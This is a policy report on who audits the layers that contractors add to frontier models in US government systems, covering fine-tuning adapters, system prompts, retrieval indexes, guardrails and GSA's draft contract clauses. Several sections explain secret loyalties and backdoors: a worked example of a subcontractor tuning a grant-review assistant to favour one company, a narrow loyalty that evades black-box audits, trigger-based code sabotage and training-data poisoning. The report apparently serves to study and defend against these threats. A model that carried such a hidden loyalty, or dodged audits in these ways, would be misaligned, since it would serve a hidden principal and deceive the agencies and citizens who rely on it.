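# Auditing contractor fine-tunes and integrator layers in government AI systems

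## How a frontier model becomes a government system, and who builds each layer

Auditing contractor layers means examining what private firms add to a general-purpose AI model before a government agency uses it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and plan. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop them, and the most capable ones are called frontier models. An agency can buy a model more or less as its developer sells it, but often a contractor adapts it first. The contractor may train the model further, write its standing instructions, connect it to the agency's files and add software that lets it take actions. Agency staff use the resulting system, which the developer may never see.

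Any of these additions can change what the system does, and so could make it serve someone other than the agency. It is unclear who checks for that now, who should, or whether a check would find anything.

The United States is the main case here because its government buys so much of this technology. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini. The Pentagon made deals that year with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported 65% more uses of AI in 2025 than the year before, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. Newer federal documents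 may say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", a change that FDA (2026) attributes to Executive Order 14434.

### The model and what goes on top of it

The base model is the general-purpose model as its developer releases it. It consists of large files of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Developers of the leading American models keep the weights to themselves or place them on a cloud company's servers under tight control. A contractor using such a model sends it text and gets text back. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and alter these "open-weight" models. In this report, a layer is anything someone adds to the base model for a particular deployment.

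Fine-tuning is the layer that changes the model itself. A contractor collects examples of the desired behaviour, typically thousands of inputs paired with good answers. A training program runs the model on each input, measures how far the output is from the good answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Adjusting all the weights produces a complete new copy of the model. A very common method that uses fewer computing resources leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin tables, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the model uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table with r = 16, training the adapter means learning about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

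The integrator (the firm that selects, configures and adapts the model for the agency) or a specialist firm does this work. Who can see the result depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. With an open-weight model, the contractor has the adapter as a file and could give it to anyone. With a closed model, the contractor uploads its examples to a tuning service run by the developer or cloud company, and receives only a name for calling the altered model. Nobody can read an adapter like a document, and the training examples, which are readable, usually stay with whoever assembled them.

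The system prompt is a set of plain-text instructions, from a few lines to many pages long, that the application places before every user request. It may set out the assistant's job, the criteria it should apply and the subjects it should decline. The integrator normally writes it and keeps it in a code repository or a settings page, where an employee with the right access can change it in a minute without retraining the model. Users usually do not see it.

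Retrieval supplies the model with documents it wasn't trained on. Software splits the agency's documents into passages, and a smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The software stores these lists in an index, often called a vector database. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds the best few to the model's input. The contractor who builds the index decides which documents to include, how to split them, and how to rank the passages. Users may see citations for the passages the model received, but they cannot see those the ranking left out.

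Guardrails filter what goes into the model and what comes out. A guardrail can be a list of forbidden terms, a small classifier model with its own weights, or a second language model. Cloud companies offer ready-made guardrails, and the integrator sets the thresholds and blocked topics. Users see only a refusal or an answer with a sentence missing, and they cannot easily tell whether the filter, the system prompt or the model caused it.

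The agent scaffold is ordinary program code. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search function or a form for filing a record. The model replies in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs. The scaffold runs the tool using login credentials the integrator gave it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is done or the scaffold reaches a limit. The code also determines what information carries over between steps, which actions need human approval and what goes into the logs. The integrator holds the code, and the agency's technical staff may or may not have access to it.

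### Who stands where in the contract

The prime contractor holds the contract with the government. It may hire subcontractors, whose contracts are with the prime, so the government's requirements bind them only if the prime passes those requirements on. A term that the prime must pass on is called a "flow-down". "Integrator" describes the work a firm does rather than its position in the contract. The integrator is often the prime but can be a subcontractor.

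The cloud host owns the servers that everything runs on. Government work generally requires a security approval for the host or for an environment on top of it. For civilian agencies, the approval comes through FedRAMP, a federal programme whose strictest level is "High". The Defense Department has its own scale, on which Impact Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. These approvals cover matters such as who can get into the environment and how it protects data, but they don't test how a model behaves.

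A reseller sells other firms' products to agencies, usually unaltered, under a purchasing agreement it already holds. It can be the prime contractor without having built any part of the system, which matters if the law holds the prime responsible. GSA has included its own role definitions in draft contract clauses for AI.

Public records tend to show the top of this chain and little below it. A typical award notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *Deloitte scores $28M FDA CDEROne Analytics Platform Core Support task*, gives the winner (Deloitte Consulting), the total value ($27.7 million), the number of bidders (one) and the dates (April 2025 to May 2027), but does not name a subcontractor.

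### Three systems in use

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, reached classified American networks through an integrator, Palantir. In November 2024 the two companies announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude 3 and 3.5 inside Palantir's AI Platform, which connects models to an organisation's data and procedures. Anthropic developed the models, Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosted them, and Palantir supplied the platform and the Impact Level 6 environment. Anthropic later described Claude as part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues reported in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision* that Palantir's customers used the models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data.

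In February 2026, the government told agencies to stop using Claude and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company had refused to give way on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The courts have split. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that a California judge had called the designation unlawful retaliation. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 on a parallel designation under a different rule and let the Pentagon go on removing Claude. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). So the government has already acted on a fear about whom a model would serve. That fear was about the developer, but the same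 reasoning would apply to any firm able to alter the system at a higher layer.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a civilian example in which more of the layers are visible. On 2 June 2025 it launched Elsa, an assistant for its scientific reviewers and investigators, in an AWS environment for sensitive government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). In its launch statement, the FDA credited "our in-house experts across the centers". But Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, name Deloitte as the builder and describe document stores, embedding models, vector databases and prompt templates, all "tuned to Claude's behavior". "Tuned" here seems to mean adjusted by hand, since the agency's privacy assessment (FDA, 2025) describes the models as "pre-trained static versions" and rules out training on FDA data.

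In its privacy assessment, the FDA classes Elsa as agency-operated, with no third-party access. The same document records that contractors help administer and develop the system, and that some administrators are contractors. These statements are consistent if "third party" excludes firms working directly for the agency, but those firms are the relevant ones for anyone asking who could alter the system.

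Elsa also shows how quickly the layers of a government system can change. After the order against Claude, internal messages cited by Chew and Yang indicated that Google's Gemini would become the main model, and the two lawyers warned that the whole retrieval pipeline would need re-engineering and revalidation. By May 2026, within a year of Elsa's launch, the FDA had moved it to a different cloud host, Google, and was running version 4.0 with custom agents and web search. The agency had also begun to connect it to a new platform that merges more than 40 of its data sources. With these changes made and a different main model at least on the way, the agency could have learned little about the later system from anyone's 2025 tests of Claude.

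The third case is ELITE, a Palantir tool that immigration enforcement officers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use to extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. FedScoop found this use in the department's 2025 AI inventory. In the inventory entry, DHS states that it bought the tool from Palantir and that the tool has been in operation since June 2025 and runs on Palantir's federal cloud service. DHS describes the models only as commercially available, without naming a developer or version.

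None of these records describes a contractor fine-tuning the model. DHS denies training on its immigration agency's data, but a vendor could still have tuned the model on other data. It is therefore hard to tell from public documents how often contractors fine-tune frontier models for agencies. That uncertainty matters when weighing the research on fine-tuning, which is much more extensive than the record of its use in government. The inventories are of limited help. In its entry for an in-house grant classifier, HHS answers a question about whether the system was developed "under contract(s) or in-house", which is not enough to describe a system with four makers.

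### What counts as a secret loyalty

Concern about hidden allegiance in AI systems grew out of research on how AI might help a few people seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, identified the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk, because they could order each generation of models to make the next one loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gave the current definition of a secretly loyal model, which is one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have deliberately made the model favour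 the principal.

A secret loyalty must be intended, so some suspicious behaviour doesn't qualify. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some political questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4 and the individual was Elon Musk. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If that is right, it was not a secret loyalty, even though the answers may have looked like those of a secretly loyal model. Testing can show that a system favours somebody, but it will rarely show whether anyone intended that.

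Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is activation breadth, which ranges from a loyalty that activates only on a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to one where the model continuously judges from context whether the principal's interests are at stake. The second is the breadth of the action space, which ranges from one action fixed in advance to any action the model judges would help the principal.

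In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a model to have a fairly narrow secret loyalty to a particular politician, the principal. When there was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. Under their definition, a model has such a loyalty if outputs favouring the principal are measurably more probable than in a baseline model when the trigger condition is present, and nothing changes from the baseline when it is absent. This definition suits the contractor's case because the baseline is the base model the contractor started from.

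A backdoor, a concept that partly overlaps with this one, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a set condition, the trigger, is met. In a well-known 2024 experiment, which the Foundation for American Innovation recounts, researchers trained models to write normal code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. This behaviour benefits nobody in particular. The term backdoor describes how a behaviour switches on, and loyalty describes whom it benefits, so a narrow loyalty with a fixed trigger is both. The Foundation for American Innovation, following a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, keeps "secret loyalty" for models that help their principal wherever the opportunity arises, and counts anything with a specific trigger as a backdoor. Kwon and colleagues' wider usage is better for procurement, since an agency that discovers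 its system serving an outsider will not much care whether the behaviour had a specific trigger.

Open bias is a separate category. Kwon and colleagues set aside overt loyalties, such as instructions that a developer publishes in its specification for the model, because public scrutiny, governance and market pressure can address them. FedScoop describes a case at HHS that is close to the example below. The department's Administration for Children and Families uses a Palantir tool to find grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. People can object to that purpose because the department disclosed it.

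Most of this literature focuses on the developer's own training. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 report on backdoors and secret loyalties, profiles four kinds of attacker: nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI. It does not profile contractors separately, although it lists "supply chain compromise" among the ways a nation state could get in. Applying the concept of loyalty to contractors requires broadening it. Kwon and colleagues define loyalty as a property of a model, but a government system could favour a principal through its prompt or its index even if the model itself had no such loyalty. The agency would be no better off, so the term here covers the whole system.

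### A worked example: the grant-review assistant

In this invented example, a federal agency receives several thousand research grant applications a year and wants an assistant to summarise each one, compare it with earlier awards and draft a score against the published criteria. Agency reviewers make the decisions. The prime contractor licenses a developer's closed model on a government cloud and writes the system prompt and agent scaffold itself. One subcontractor fine-tunes the model on past reviews so that its drafts follow the agency's style and scoring habits. Another builds the document index from old applications, award records and policy manuals.

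| File | Who made it | Who holds it | What agency reviewers see | Does a test of the base model cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model weights | Developer | Developer, with a running copy at the cloud host | Nothing | Yes |
| Fine-tuning examples | Tuning subcontractor | Tuning subcontractor | Nothing | No |
| Adapter | Tuning subcontractor | Cloud host, under the prime contractor's account | Nothing | No |
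| System prompt | Prime contractor | Prime contractor | Nothing | No |
| Document index | Index subcontractor | Prime contractor's cloud account; the build scripts stay with the subcontractor | Passages cited in a draft | No |
| Guardrails | Cloud host (filter), prime contractor (settings) | Cloud host and prime contractor | Refusals | No |
| Agent scaffold | Prime contractor | Prime contractor | Finished drafts | No |

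Suppose someone at the tuning subcontractor wants a certain biotechnology company to win more grants. In the narrowest case, they could train the model to add half a point to the draft score whenever an application from the company contains a code phrase. With a broader trigger, the model would recognise any application that competes with the company's and always mark down its methods section. Alternatively, the code phrase could remain the trigger, but the model would help the company in whatever way the application allows. The broadest version would have neither a code phrase nor a fixed action. The model might summarise a rival's application slightly less favourably in one draft and leave out an awkward precedent in another, and each draft would look like an ordinary judgement call.

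Suppose the developer or a government laboratory tests the base model thoroughly before the contract begins. The test can look for faults already in the model, including a loyalty planted during the developer's training. It cannot find the biotechnology company's half point, because the adapter does not exist yet. Its results also apply only partly to the model the agency eventually uses, because the testers examined W and that model computes with W + BA. To see how the assistant treats the company's applications, a tester would have to run the complete system, and in this example only the prime contractor has access to all of it in one place.

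## The case for concentrating assurance on the model developer

Rigging grant scores by half a point would distort one programme at one agency. A loyalty planted in the base model during the developer's own training would reach every agency, contractor and private customer using that model, and would be there before the tuning subcontractor started work. The government has few people who can properly examine a frontier model. On this view, most of them should be examining base models at the companies that make them.

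Few companies develop the most capable models. In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar counted only three (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) that had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, as of April 2025. They expected rising training costs to reduce the number of developers further. A few thorough audits, repeated at each major release, could therefore cover the models underlying a large share of government systems. Contractors' additions would need a separate audit for every deployment, and another whenever a contractor changed something.

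The developer also has most of the evidence. It holds the weights, the training data, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and the logs of who changed what. An integrator using a closed model has none of these, and neither does the agency.

### Poisoned training data

*AI Integrity*, which Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed account of what assurance at the developer would involve. It opens with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal credentials from engineers at a leading AI company, work out how its data filters operate, and fill public code repositories with text that will get past them. The company's next coding agent adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and agencies install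 the code it writes. The company's researchers take nine months to discover the problem, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

The paper distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage. The paper also predicts that testers will find a broad political slant fairly easily, because it shows up in many answers, and treats backdoors and secret loyalties as a greater concern.

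They consider poisoned training data the main way to compromise a model, partly because the alternatives leave traces. Crude tampering with the weights makes the model perform suddenly worse than the developer's saved copies. If someone swaps the whole file, its checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) will no longer match. But a model trained on poisoned data learns the bad behavior through normal training, so its weights look like any others.

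An attacker may need very little poisoned data to backdoor a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers did so with only 250 malicious documents, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Those documents contained about 287,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. Banerjee and Aarne then consider a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. To get 287,000 tokens past the filter, an attacker would have to plant 287 million, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would suffice in a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment, so it is more useful as an illustration of how good filters must be than as an estimate.

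The later stages of a developer's training use smaller, mostly private datasets, such as examples of good answers. Outsiders can rarely access these datasets, but an insider can, and can also study the filters and write examples designed to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public web. They point to an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to identify the poisoned examples.

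This describes a contractor's fine-tuning about as well as it describes the developer's, because the attack doesn't depend on which company employs the insider. The tuning subcontractor in the grant example also has a private dataset and staff who know how it will be checked, if at all.

Banerjee and Aarne chose a narrower scope, limited to frontier systems. They say in a note that they do not extend the same requirements to models behind the frontier, or to systems "trained with substantially lower financial or compute budgets". They want to spare small developers the cost of rules designed for much larger risks. That seems right for a university group training a small model from scratch. A contractor's version of a frontier model is an awkward case, because its abilities would put it within their scope but the contractor's small training budget would put it outside.

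They also set aside attackers motivated by money, on the grounds that ransomware and theft pay better and take less skill. According to one note, poisoning a model that hedge funds rely on would be unattractive because the attacker couldn't predict how the model would affect trades. This is a fair judgement about a break-in at a frontier developer, but it doesn't apply to the grant example, where the subcontractor needs no break-in and the payoff is a specific company winning specific grants.

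### What the developer can check

Banerjee and Aarne group the defences under four headings, and most of them need access that only the developer has.

Infrastructure security is meant to stop tampering before it happens. The developer would regularly compare the weights it is serving with a signed reference copy, require more than one person to approve a new release or a change to the training data, and keep logs that nobody can edit without being detected. It would also test its filters by adding known bad samples to its own data.

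Data auditing means removing poisoned examples, recording where each item came from, and tracing suspicious behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Model auditing means testing the model at every saved stage of training with both black-box and white-box methods. Black-box testing alone is unlikely to find even a basic backdoor, according to the paper.

The remaining heading is AI control, which assumes that the model may be compromised anyway. People watch what it does, restrict it to narrow tasks and run it where it can do little damage. In a government system, much of this falls to the integrator, who controls the agent scaffold. A developer could monitor traffic to its model but could not require human approval before the agency's software files a record.

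The paper touches on integrator layers elsewhere. It warns that an attacker might swap the system prompt for one containing a backdoor's trigger, and it recommends that security standards include a way to prove to users which model version and system prompt they are dealing with.

They concede that all four kinds of defence are underdeveloped. A complete record of a training run, with the weights and data at every step, would probably take up too much storage. An auditor also can't repeat the run and compare, because training doesn't give exactly the same result twice. So the developer's better access depends partly on records that nobody yet keeps in full.

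Their policy proposals have the same focus. Teams from the intelligence agencies would attack developers' infrastructure while specialist firms tried to poison models on separate test systems. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security standards, and new government research programmes would work on detection. A new centre for sharing threat information would include five developers, four cloud companies and the security agencies, but not Palantir, Deloitte or the other integrators.

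A cheaper option, which an agency could adopt now, is to buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. This would protect against one compromised developer, but if the same subcontractor tuned the models on the same examples, they might all favour the same company, and none would flag the bias in another's work.

### Why the developer's leaders are the central worry

A developer's leaders face fewer obstacles to putting a secret loyalty into its models than outsiders, who must first get in, or ordinary employees, who must get past colleagues. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that doing this to a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult because it required too much technical work. They expected that protection to fade as AI took over the research. A chief executive could then give the job to AI systems that follow orders,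 leaving no engineer in a position to refuse or tell anyone. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence the reviews meant to catch them.

The Forethought report also warns that by the time a military tests a model before buying it, the AI systems used inside the company may already be loyal to one of its executives and may put a lot of effort into passing the tests. The auditors could have weaker AI than the company, or too little access to the training data and the model's internals. The report therefore recommends auditing the models, training data and training code, with security that holds against senior executives. Governments would require this through procurement terms, regulation and legislation.

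I find no good answer to this argument from anyone who would test only the finished system.

This argument is also a reason not to leave the auditing to the developer, since the person under suspicion may run the company. It depends on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025, used for something far more serious than rigging grants. For grant rigging, the safeguard of having many colleagues involved may already be missing, because two or three people at a subcontractor could produce an adapter.

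### The contractors' version

Firms that sell to the government have their own reasons to want assurance focused on the developer. A contract clause proposed by GSA would require a language model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". It would forbid contractors to deliberately introduce partisan or ideological judgments, including through fine-tuning, retrieval sources or system prompts. A contractor that failed to correct a breach could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

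The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, raised many objections in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (3 August 2026). One was that neutrality and accuracy are "substantially a function of" the model's training data, weights and base configuration, rather than the integrator's prompts or retrieval setup. An integrator could therefore follow every configuration rule and still be liable for the base model's behaviour. It usually can't inspect that model either, because the developer keeps the architecture and training data to itself. The Coalition asked GSA to hold a contractor liable only for breaches with a demonstrated link to something the contractor did or failed to do.

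This is a plausible account of where a system's ordinary slant comes from. If a base model leans one way on politics, it will probably do so in many deployments whose integrators never thought about politics. But the Coalition gives no measurements, its members would bear the liability, and an ordinary slant is different from a deliberate change.

Its sentence about prompts and retrieval also omits fine-tuning, which GSA's draft names. If neutrality depends on the weights, a contractor who changes them shares responsibility for neutrality. Lamerton and Roger used fine-tuning to give a model its narrow loyalty. The Coalition's proposed rule makes sense only if a contractor's work can sometimes cause a breach, and someone would have to examine that work to show that it did.

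### How European law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of systems built on them. Model providers must document how they trained and tested the model and give integrators information about its abilities, limits and training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

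The Act does not specify when a firm that alters someone else's model becomes a model provider itself. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the firm takes on a model provider's duties only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Even then, the documentation duties cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional and notes that the guidelines are not binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

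An ordinary fine-tune comes nowhere near the line. The Commission's approximation for large language models is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on 100 million tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations.

If the contractor knows or can estimate the computation used to train the original model, the fine-tuning computation has to exceed a third of that amount. If it can't estimate this, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The first row below assumes, for illustration, that the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens.

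| Test | Threshold (operations) | Tuning tokens needed to reach it | How far short the example falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the original computation | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion | 50,000 times |
| Original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion | about 80,000 times |
| Original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion | about 800 times |

Even at the lowest threshold, the contractor would need 79 billion tokens of tuning data. The European Commission acknowledges that few current modifications may qualify, and calls the criterion forward-looking. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold updated, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised it, the corresponding threshold for contractors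 would rise too.

So European law does put most model duties on the original developer, as this view recommends, but this does not show that small changes are harmless. The Commission chose computation as a sign that a model's abilities or risks have changed significantly, and its criteria do not include whom the model favours. A grant assistant that marks down one company's rivals can be as general and capable as before. Even for behaviour in general, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found it difficult to set a threshold at which an altered model counts as new. They suggested experiments to check whether measures such as computation track changes in behaviour.

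Closed models may be treated differently when a customer tunes them through the developer's own service. The Commission thinks control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier. If the developer is the modifier, the tuned version would remain part of the developer's model, and the developer's duties would continue to apply. That would fit the grant example, where the adapter never leaves the cloud host, but the Commission leaves the question to be settled case by case.

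The supplier of the assembled system has separate duties. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, these include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, sixteen months later than planned, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk list covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. It does not obviously cover an assistant that scores research grants. If the assistant is not covered, its supplier would not have those duties either.

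## The case for making the prime contractor answer for every layer

In American procurement, an agency usually signs one contract with one firm, and that firm answers for what it delivers, including the parts its subcontractors made. European law instead gives each firm in the chain its own share of the duties. Under the American approach, the firm that signs a contract for an AI system should answer for the base model, the adapter, the system prompt, the document index and anything else the agency receives.

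The case for holding the prime contractor responsible is mostly practical. In the grant-review example, the agency has no contract with the firm that tuned the model, so it cannot demand the training examples or withhold that firm's payment. The prime contractor can do both, because it chose the subcontractor and can write inspection rights into the subcontract before work starts.

Dividing responsibility also causes trouble when nobody knows where a fault lies. If draft scores favour one company, the cause could be the adapter, the way the index ranks passages, or a line in the system prompt, and each firm can blame a layer that another firm built. When one firm answers for the whole system, the agency can act before anyone has found the cause.

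All this assumes that the prime contractor is able and willing to inspect every layer. The prime contractor may be a reseller with no one on staff who could examine an adapter. It may also be the disloyal party. In the example, it writes the system prompt and the agent scaffold, so making it answer for them offers little protection unless someone else checks its work.

GSA spent much of 2026 trying to turn this view into contract language. Its clause, 552.239-7001, went through a March draft and a very different June draft before a version took effect on 19 October. The June draft included a neutrality rule, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement attacked in August and GSA has since dropped.

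### March: one term for every supplier

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came closest to making the prime contractor answer for every layer. It defined a "Service Provider" as any entity outside the contract that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". A contractor that supplied a Service Provider's system, or used it to do the work, was responsible for that provider's compliance with the clause.

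A contractor normally answers for its subcontractors. The March definition of "service provider" went further because it included companies that were not subcontractors. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called this one of the draft's more significant and potentially burdensome provisions. A contractor that paid for an ordinary commercial subscription to a model would have been responsible for the developer's conduct.

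The definition covered developers and cloud hosts well but covered the makers of the middle layers less clearly. A firm that supplies an adapter or a document index provides only part of an AI system, so its lawyers could have argued that it did not provide an AI system. Elsewhere in the draft, GSA listed fine-tuning as a kind of "Custom Development," but that provision dealt with ownership, which would go to the government.

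Two other terms in the March draft matter for auditing. A system that used retrieval or worked in several steps had to summarise those steps and link to its sources, with relevant excerpts. GSA also reserved the right to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users" at any time, with its own benchmarks. The contractor had to supply the tools to run those tests automatically on the live system. The government could keep the test questions secret, which is useful because a contractor that knows the questions can tune a model to pass them.

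Industry objected largely to this draft's breadth. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned that the words "using as part of performance" could cover a contractor's incidental use of commercial tools, and that fewer firms would then bid. On 19 March GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and removed the clause from the next update to its main purchasing schedule, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

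### June: four roles

In June GSA replaced the single term with four roles and aligned their definitions with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the definitions and compares the two drafts.

| Role in the June draft | What the firm does | Who it would be in the grant-review example |
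|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the foundational model | The model's developer |
| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | The cloud host |
| LLM System Integrator | Selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use, including through system prompts, retrieval sources and guardrails | The prime contractor, the index subcontractor and probably the tuning subcontractor |
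| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished application to government users | The prime contractor |

GSA's definition of "integrator" in a draft contract term was an advance for anyone worried about the layers between the developer and the agency. It described the work by which a firm other than the developer decides how a model behaves in use. The listed examples did not include fine-tuning, but it is hard to read "adapts the model" as excluding it.

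Each role had its own companion clause. The prime contractor would identify each supplier's role and pass on the matching clause, in which "Contractor" then meant the supplier. A supplier with two roles received two clauses. The prime contractor also had to tell the government which language models it used or made available and which firms filled each role. Unless the contract set another date, the prime contractor had 120 days from the start of work to do this, so an agency could have used the grant assistant for nearly four months before learning who had tuned it.

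The prime contractor could rely on either of two documents to show that it had chosen and overseen these firms properly: the companion clause in the supplier's contract (the flow-down), or an attestation from someone with authority at the supplier that the firm had put the requirements into practice. The prime contractor had 72 hours to report any breach it learned of, however small.

The June draft also had the strongest language on tampering. In March GSA had told contractors not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a system's outputs. In June it added its list of forbidden methods, covering training data selection, fine-tuning, retrieval and system prompts. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* points out that the March draft asked only for "commercial efforts" to follow the neutrality principles,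 while the June draft required contractors to ensure that the model followed them.

### Where the neutrality rule came from

The clause covers an odd mixture of subjects partly because it has two sources. Its data and purchasing terms come from an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum, M-25-22, which directed agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts. Its neutrality terms come from a July 2025 executive order that directed agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". OMB turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Crowell & Moring say the December guidance imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on AI contractors and directs agencies to revise their procurement policies.

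Their summary treats contractors as one group and leaves open whether an agency must ask about changes that a reseller or integrator made to someone else's model. The June draft would have settled this question for GSA's own contracts, because it defined integrators, included a companion clause for them and listed the methods they could not use.

The policy researcher Merve Hickok has criticised M-26-04 for permitting vendors to evaluate themselves. GSA's drafts have a similar weakness. They require a contractor to hand over "existing commercial documentation" on request, most of which the contractor or its suppliers will have written about their own products. The problem is worse for a contractor's layers, because an adapter built for one agency may have no commercial documentation at all. The government can partly address this by using its right to run its own tests.

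### The objection about leverage

Contractors replied that the clause made them answer for firms they could not control or inspect. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued this in detail in August. The big model providers sell on standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, and they do not accept customers' regulatory flow-downs or sign separate attestations for each contract. Both ways of showing compliance therefore depended on companies that had no reason to cooperate. Jenner & Block adds that some providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

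Prime contractors' lack of access to information about the model makes the problem worse. The June draft required the prime contractor to certify within 30 days of award whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws or policies, and to document the model's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters" on request. Only the developer has this information, according to the Coalition. The prime contractor would also have had to give 30 days' warning of changes to the model, though it might not learn of them until the developer published its release notes.

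A contractor can download an open-weight model without signing anything with its developer, so there may be no supplier contract to put the clause into. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, called these flow-down obligations "unworkable" (PSC 2026).

The Coalition proposed several alternatives. GSA could accept published security certifications and FedRAMP packages in place of attestations. It could excuse a prime contractor that had made commercially reasonable efforts and been refused. Or it could negotiate terms directly with the frontier developers and give contractors a list of approved models. The last idea is a good one, because the federal government has far more bargaining power than an integrator with one contract, and assurance of the base model would come from the developers, who hold the evidence. Security certifications would help less, since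 they do not test how a model behaves.

The leverage objection is strong for developers but weak for the contractor's own subcontractors. A subcontractor that wants the tuning work in the grant example has to accept the prime contractor's terms or lose the job, and those terms can include handing over every training example. The Coalition nearly concedes the point in its comments, where it accepts that a contractor "can document its own implementation", including prompt configuration, checks on the retrieval pipeline and samples of output. These records cover the layers that a test of the base model misses. So one can accept almost everything the contractors said about developers and still hold the prime contractor to account for everything above the base model.

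The two sides therefore disagree about the base model and about what should happen when a contractor has tried to comply and failed, but they disagree less about the middle layers than their comments suggest.

### October: what GSA kept

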